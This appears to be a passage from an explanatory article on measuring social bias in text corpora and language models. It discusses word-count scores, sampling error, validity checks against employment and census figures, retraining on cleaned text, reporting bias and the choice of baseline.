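Chance would also have raised the scores more for attributes with many values. In the bedtime stories, each model wrote 540 stories per nationality in each language. If a keyword appeared in 5% of stories for every nationality, the expected max-minus-min score across the 27 nationalities would be almost 4 percentage points. For the same keyword, the expected score across the three words for the child, with 4,860 stories each, would be about 0.5 points. The samples of Le Jeune and colleagues are smaller still when split by language. With 36 stories for each of 11 world regions, a trait with a true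 rate of 10% in every region would have an expected score of about 16 points.

*InsideOut* gives a real example in which the groups are ten countries. It prompts a model to play a reporter who interviews local people in one of the countries, with 400 prompts per country. Another model then judges whether the reporter comes across as an insider or an outsider to the culture. The judge labels a whole script instead of counting words, but the arithmetic is the same. For all five models, the share of outsider scripts was lowest for the United States and highest for Papua New Guinea.

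| Model | United States | Papua New Guinea | Max-minus-min | Max-minus-min without Papua New Guinea | Average of the other nine minus the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 72.5% | 66.0 | 63.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94.0% | 78.3 | 47.2 | 38.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 85.0% | 80.3 | 65.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 86.6% | 77.4 | 58.4 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.0% | 79.2% | 58.2 | 46.3 | 39.2 |

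Sampling error cannot explain gaps this large. With 400 scripts per country, the expected max-minus-min score would be less than 8 points if all ten countries had the same true rate. But the choice of summary changes which model looks worst. Llama has the second-highest max-minus-min score and the lowest average gap, because its result for Papua New Guinea was very different from its results for the other nine countries. Without Papua New Guinea, Llama's score falls by 31 points, while GPT-4o's falls by only 2.

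## Checks against outside records, fairness tests and retrained models

A high score could come from a stereotype, an accurate account of who does which job, or a quirk of the word list. Researchers need evidence from outside the counts to find out which, and to test whether the score predicts how a model behaves.

Bommasani and Liang list eight criteria that a bias measure should meet to be trusted. The criteria come from measurement modelling, which social scientists use to check measures of things they cannot observe directly, such as prejudice.

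| Criterion | What the measure must show | How Bommasani and Liang tested their own measures |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Its results look sensible | Stereotyped occupations should lean the expected way |
| Content validity | Its formula matches the definition of bias | By argument |
| Convergent validity | It agrees with credible measures of the same thing | Word counts against human readers |
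| Predictive validity | It predicts related things | Employment figures for 104 professions |
| Hypothesis validity | It helps to answer research questions | Whether GPT-2, an early language model, amplifies bias |
| Consequential validity | Its use has good effects | Left to later experience |
| Agreement between annotators | Different people reach the same judgements | Five researchers labelled the same passages |
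| Sensitivity | It stays stable when details change | Shorter word lists and other distances |

The max-minus-min score has good content validity if bias is defined as unequal rates, because the score is zero exactly when all the rates are equal. But its face validity is poor, because an unfiltered ranking puts "the" and "to" near the top.

### Occupations, names and word ratings

*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* tests a count-based score against three outside records. The score is the difference between a word's PMI with female label words and its PMI with male ones, which equals the logarithm of a two-group ratio. The counts come from English Wikipedia (1.2 billion tokens) and film and television subtitles (2.4 billion). The first record is the share of women in each US occupation in 2015. The second is the share of women among people with each androgynous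 name on a list, taken from the 1990 US census. The third is the Glasgow Norms, human ratings of 5,500 words that include how masculine or feminine each word seems.

The study also tested two kinds of word embedding, GloVe and skip-gram. These represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The table gives the correlation between each score and each record.

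| Text and record | PMI | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, occupations | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia, names | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia, word ratings | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Subtitles, occupations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Subtitles, names | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Subtitles, word ratings | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Counting words works about as well here as the more complex methods. A correlation of 0.69 means the PMI score accounts for roughly half of the variation in the share of women across occupations. When the study gave less weight to words with noisy scores, the PMI correlations for occupations rose to 0.79 in Wikipedia and 0.81 in the subtitles, so sampling error had lowered the original correlations. The high correlations for names show mainly that the score can detect gender at all.

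The main advantage of the PMI score is that people can interpret it. "Nurse" scores 1.3172 in Wikipedia, and e^1.3172 is 3.73, so "nurse" is 3.73 times as likely near female label words as near male ones. This ratio compares two values of P(w|g), but a reader could mistake it for a comparison of P(g|w) and conclude that 79% of Wikipedia's nurses are women. In the same research group's other study of Wikipedia, male label words were about three times as common as female ones. If that holds here, only about 56% of the uses of "nurse" near a label word are near a female one.

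Embedding scores can't be read this way, because they also depend on indirect links through other words. In the subtitles, "evil" leans male by PMI but female by an embedding score, and the embedding result is hard to trace to particular sentences. The indirect links do help with rare words. An embedding can place "nourish" near "nurture" because the two have similar neighbours, even if "nourish" seldom appears near a gendered word. The PMI score uses only the few occurrences of "nourish" itself, which left its result inconclusive, so the study recommends counting synonyms and word forms together.

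*On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, estimates the PMI score's uncertainty with the log-odds variance formula, without the pseudo-counts. The standard error for "nurse" in groups A and B of the earlier example is 0.5, so the 95% interval for the ratio of 4 runs from 1.5 to 10.7. Clustering within documents would widen the interval.

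*Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) makes a similar comparison across places, using embeddings trained on tweets from 99 countries and from US states. Some of the language biases were associated with gaps in opportunity and status between women and men.

### Accurate description or prejudice?

Agreement with employment figures shows that a score tracks something real, but not that it detects prejudice. If one newspaper's scores matched the workforce exactly and another's doubled every difference, both would correlate perfectly with the employment figures, because correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever its slope.

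Bommasani and Liang give a reason to treat the agreement as evidence of bias. They expect the attitudes that affect what people write to also affect whom they hire, so a valid measure of one should predict the other. Their embedding-based score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with gender differences in employment in 2010, and 0.83 with the changes over the twentieth century. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares averages for about ten decades, and any two quantities that changed steadily over the century would correlate strongly. Both correlations would also appear if unprejudiced writers had described the people who held each job.

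A mismatch with employment figures is just as ambiguous. "Librarian" is associated with men in Wikipedia, although most US librarians are women. Bommasani and Liang explain that the librarians Wikipedia covers tend to have run national or university libraries, and that men historically held most of those posts. The counts may therefore be accurate for these librarians but not for librarians in general.

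Human ratings come closer to measuring stereotypes, but what they measure depends on what people are asked to rate. The Glasgow Norms record whether a word seems masculine or feminine, which isn't insulting in itself. In the story experiment by Le Jeune and colleagues, raters judged harm and prevalence separately, and considered some associations both harmful and common in reality. Experiments that vary only a label, such as the one with identical student essays, avoid part of the problem.

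### Association bias and unequal performance

Removing an association does not necessarily help the group it concerns. Cabello and colleagues show this with an invented example. Four groups of people live in the north, east, west and south, and a program classifies their messages as positive, negative or neutral. Each group uses the name of another region as a negative word. Southerners, for instance, use "northern" as an insult, while northerners never use it.

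The program learns that "northern" is negative, which is an association bias against northerners. Removing that association doesn't help northern users, because their messages don't contain the word, and it harms southern users, because the program can no longer recognise some of their complaints. If every message were a single word, the program would have perfect accuracy for all four groups before the removal, but would have to guess on a quarter of southern messages afterwards.

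The change would help northerners only if they used "northern" more often than other people or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and cite several studies that contradict it. On Chinese social media, for example, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a writer is a young woman. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, because members of the group use them differently from outsiders.

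Cabello and colleagues then tested 13 fill-in-the-blank language models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They measured association between gender and 60 occupations in three ways. One compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences such as "[blank] is a chef", and the other two compare vectors. To measure performance, they used men's and women's completions of sentences such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to [blank]". They checked how often each model's first guess matched the men's and the women's answers, and how highly the model ranked those answers. RoBERTa-base had one of the stronger associations by the probability measure (−2.32, where zero is neutral) but one of the smallest gaps in performance between men's and women's answers.

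They concluded that the two are uncorrelated, but published only the signs of the correlations. When the direction of the bias is ignored, five of the six correlations calculated from their tables are between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth, between one of the vector measures and the gap in how highly models ranked people's answers, is 0.61. One value that high among six could be due to chance. But with only 13 models, many of them closely related, an observed correlation of zero is also compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. The performance gaps were also small, at most 1.63 (apparently in percentage points), so there was little variation to predict.

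The invented example shows that the two kinds of bias can be independent. The experiment is weaker evidence that they usually are, because it covers only English and two genders, and none of its measures counts words in text.

### From training text to model output

Training text should predict a model's associations better than it predicts the model's performance for different users, but the evidence is mixed even for associations. In *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024), Hansen, Andersen and colleagues counted mentions of 18 diseases near words for race and gender in RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens that imitates the training data of the first Llama model. They compared the counts with US disease rates and with patient cases written by GPT-4.

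The text over-represented Black people for every disease except hepatitis B. GPT-4 over-represented them even more, especially for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis. The text under-represented Hispanic people for tuberculosis, while GPT-4 over-represented them. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between that data and this text.

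Bommasani and Liang compared gender bias in GPT-2 with gender bias in its training data. They measured slightly less bias in 250,000 passages that the model generated without a prompt than in the training data, but more in the model's internal representations. Whether GPT-2 appeared to amplify bias therefore depended on whether they measured its output or its representations.

Soetan's audit of hospital notes adds little evidence. Most of a medical model's significant shifts went in the opposite direction to the word counts, but the paper reports 32 significant results and lists only 17, and its correction for multiple tests covers only 17. It also compares predictions for groups such as Black women with counts that combine women and men.

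### Models trained on cleaned text

A more direct test is to change the text, train a model on it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* does this with a 50-million-token sample of news, web pages and Wikipedia. Its pipeline has four steps, described here for gender:

1. GPT-4.1 suggests words for each group, and a person removes unsuitable ones. This left 142 pairs of words.
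2. A program counts these words. In the original text, 72% were male, which gives a representation score of 0.216 by HELM's formula.
3. Language models look for stereotypes in sentences that mention either group, and the pipeline deletes the strongest ones. It deleted 13,452 of about 510,000 sentences.
4. A program replaces male words with female ones in some of the remaining sentences.

The simple version of the last step swaps words at random. The careful version skips historical and political sentences and uses a language model to check each result for grammar and facts. The careful version lowered the representation score to 0.080, compared with 0.121 for the simple version, and a human judged 77% of its decisions correct, compared with 40%. Both did worse on religion, where the careful version was right 46% of the time and the simple version 6%, because writers seldom mention a religion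 unless the sentence is about it.

The pipeline measures representation in the text but not association. Some algebra suggests that association should fall too. If the swapped sentences are typical of text about men, they make the text about women more like it:

new gap = old gap × (amount of text about women before) / (amount of text about women after)

With the careful version's figures, the gap between male and female rates would shrink by about a third for every word.

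The researchers then gave three existing models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, extra training on the cleaned text. They also trained copies on the unchanged text, a comparison that many earlier studies had left out. Llama 3.1 8B's bias scores improved more with the unchanged text. On RedditBias, where zero means no bias, its score went from −4.75 to −1.55 after training on the carefully cleaned text and to −1.16 after training on the unchanged text. On CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences and has an ideal score of 50%, it went from 64% to 62.5% with cleaned text and to 60% with unchanged text. Its accuracy on a general test of common sense fell from 60% to about 54% in both cases.

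A simpler test gave clearer results. Each model completed prompts such as "The nurse is a" 2,000 times, half for occupations stereotyped as female and half for those stereotyped as male. The table shows the percentage of gendered words that were female, calculated from the published scores. For the cleaned text, it uses the careful version.

| Model and extra training | "Female" occupations | "Male" occupations | Difference |
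|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, none | 78.0 | 35.7 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, unchanged text | 84.5 | 29.4 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, cleaned text | 94.9 | 64.6 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, none | 72.7 | 24.8 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, unchanged text | 72.1 | 19.0 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cleaned text | 87.0 | 50.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 71.1 | 21.0 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged text | 60.0 | 19.6 | 40.4 |
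| Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned text | 74.5 | 47.4 | 27.1 |

The researchers describe this as less bias for male-stereotyped occupations and over-correction for female-stereotyped ones. The result looks more favourable when representation and association are considered separately. The models trained on cleaned text used more female words for both kinds of occupation, which is a change in representation. The difference between the two kinds, which is the association, was smaller in all three models than with unchanged text.

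The result also depends on the choice of score. By odds ratio, the association fell by about 40% to 50% in the two Llama models but only from 13 to 10 in Qwen, whose shares were already close to 100% for "female" occupations. The study reports only one training run per model and dataset, with a fixed random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

These results do not show what would happen if a developer cleaned all of a model's training text from the start. The extra training used about 19 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the text the models had already learned from.

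A change that reduces bias by one measure may increase it by another. Bommasani and Liang examined eight cases in which researchers had altered word embeddings to reduce bias. Each alteration lowered the score it was designed to lower, but by Bommasani and Liang's own measure, bias fell in one case, stayed the same in another and rose in six. Bordia and Bowman's penalty had similarly mixed effects on two versions of their score.

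### Negation, quotation and irony

A count treats "women are not bad drivers" the same as "women are bad drivers". An article that quotes a racist speech to condemn it adds to the same counts as the speech itself.

Such errors have a limited effect if they are equally common for every group. If 5% of a word's uses are negated in each group's text, every rate is too high by the same proportion, and so is the word's max-minus-min score. But the errors may well be uneven, because writers who argue against a stereotype repeat it mostly next to the group it concerns. A group with many defenders could therefore get a high score.

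Bommasani and Liang's comparison of automatic counts with human judgments partly addresses the objection. They asked people which gender each occupation was associated with in passages from Wikipedia. With three-sentence passages, the rank correlation between the answers and the counts was 0.90. The published scores range from −0.5 to 0.5 and appear to be the female share minus one half, so they are easy to convert to percentages.

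| Occupation | Female share, human readers | Female share, automatic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 87% | 60% |
| Dancer | 67% | 54% |
| Librarian | 40% | 23% |
| Pilot | 8% | 24% |
| Soldier | 3% | 14% |
| Carpenter | 0% | 13% |

The counts put the occupations in nearly the right order but understate the differences. Nurses and carpenters are 87 points apart according to the readers and 47 according to the counts, probably because many nearby gendered words refer to someone other than the worker. The test covered only eight occupations, including "businessman" and "businesswoman". It also did not distinguish between passages that asserted, denied or mocked a stereotype.

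A language model can use more context than a word count, but it also makes mistakes. The stereotype detector in the cleaning pipeline had trouble with negated stereotypes and reached 80% accuracy on a difficult sample of real text. For a short list of high-scoring words, reading a random sample of the passages is still the most reliable check.

### Word lists that decide the result

Researchers can unintentionally influence the result through their choice of label words. Some published lists include "nurse" as a female label word. In a study that used such a list, every use of the word "nurse" would count as evidence that the text links nursing to women.

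The cleaning pipeline requires each label word to name the group, belong to only one group, carry no stereotype and not be a personal name. Under these rules, its reviewer removed "manager" from the male list, "monk" from the Buddhist list and "conservative" from the Jewish list. The rules leave some groups with few words. The list for middle-aged people has only 19, compared with 83 for young people, because words such as "parent" fit several ages.

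In two tests, changing the length of the word lists had little effect on the results. When Bommasani and Liang cut each group's list to three words, the new scores for Wikipedia had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the originals. In the cleaning pipeline, the representation score for gender changed little once the list had 30 words. But changing a list's length cannot reveal a mistake that runs through the whole list, such as missing every passage that identifies people by name. A stronger test would have two people write lists independently and compare the resulting rankings.

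### Unusual things get mentioned more

Writers often leave out what they expect readers to assume, a tendency known as reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text mentions an object's colour less often if the object has one typical colour. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), "yellow banana" is less likely to appear than "green banana". Reporting bias also affects events. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites work by Gordon and Van Durme showing that news text mentions plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes.

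Marking, as in "male nurse", is one form of reporting bias, and it can reverse an association. Suppose a collection describes 900 female nurses and 100 male ones, and writers specify the gender of 1% of the women and 30% of the men. The text will contain "female nurse" 9 times and "male nurse" 30 times. Pronoun counts are less affected, because English writers normally use "she" for a woman whether or not her gender is surprising.

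Grammar does not mark race the way it marks gender. In Hansen and colleagues' data, 43% of disease mentions had a gender word within 50 words on either side, but only 8% had a race word. Of the race words, 46% were terms for Black people, who make up 12% of the US population, and 38% were terms for white people, who make up 58%. They suggest that writers often treat white as the default and leave it unstated. Some of the excess of terms for Black people may also come from "black" used as a colour.

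Large language models can partly overcome reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects. Larger models such as GPT-3 and PaLM came much closer to human answers than smaller ones, which tended to repeat patterns in their training text. This helps users, but it makes a large model's associations harder to predict from word counts.

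### Choosing a baseline

The max-minus-min score treats equal rates as the ideal, which is wrong for some words. A medical text that mentioned prostate cancer equally often for men and women would be inaccurate. For "nurse", the direction of the bias depends on the baseline. About nine in ten US nurses are women, so if half the population is female, a woman is roughly nine times as likely as a man to be a nurse. Wikipedia's ratio of 3.73 is therefore too high if the ideal is equal rates, but too low if the ideal is to match the workforce.

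The score can accommodate another baseline. Suppose group A in the earlier example is women and group B is men, with 100,000 tokens each and "nurse" occurring 20 and 5 times. A researcher would:

1. Divide the 25 occurrences according to the reference. With nine in ten for women, the expected counts are 22.5 and 2.5.
2. Subtract the expected counts from the real ones, which leaves −2.5 for women and +2.5 for men.
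3. Convert these to rates and subtract the lowest from the highest.

The result is 5 per 100,000 tokens, with men above expectation. The ordinary score is 15 per 100,000, with women on top.

Employment figures are not a neutral baseline either, since they partly reflect past discrimination. A text that matched them exactly could still discourage men from nursing. Hansen and colleagues warn that if text mentioned every group in proportion to its share of the population, models might hardly ever mention small groups such as Pacific Islanders. They conclude that no distribution is clearly ideal, and that the right one depends on what the model is for. A tool that helps doctors with diagnosis needs to reflect that lupus is much more common in women. For a tool that writes children's stories about hospitals, equal numbers of male and female nurses might be a better target.
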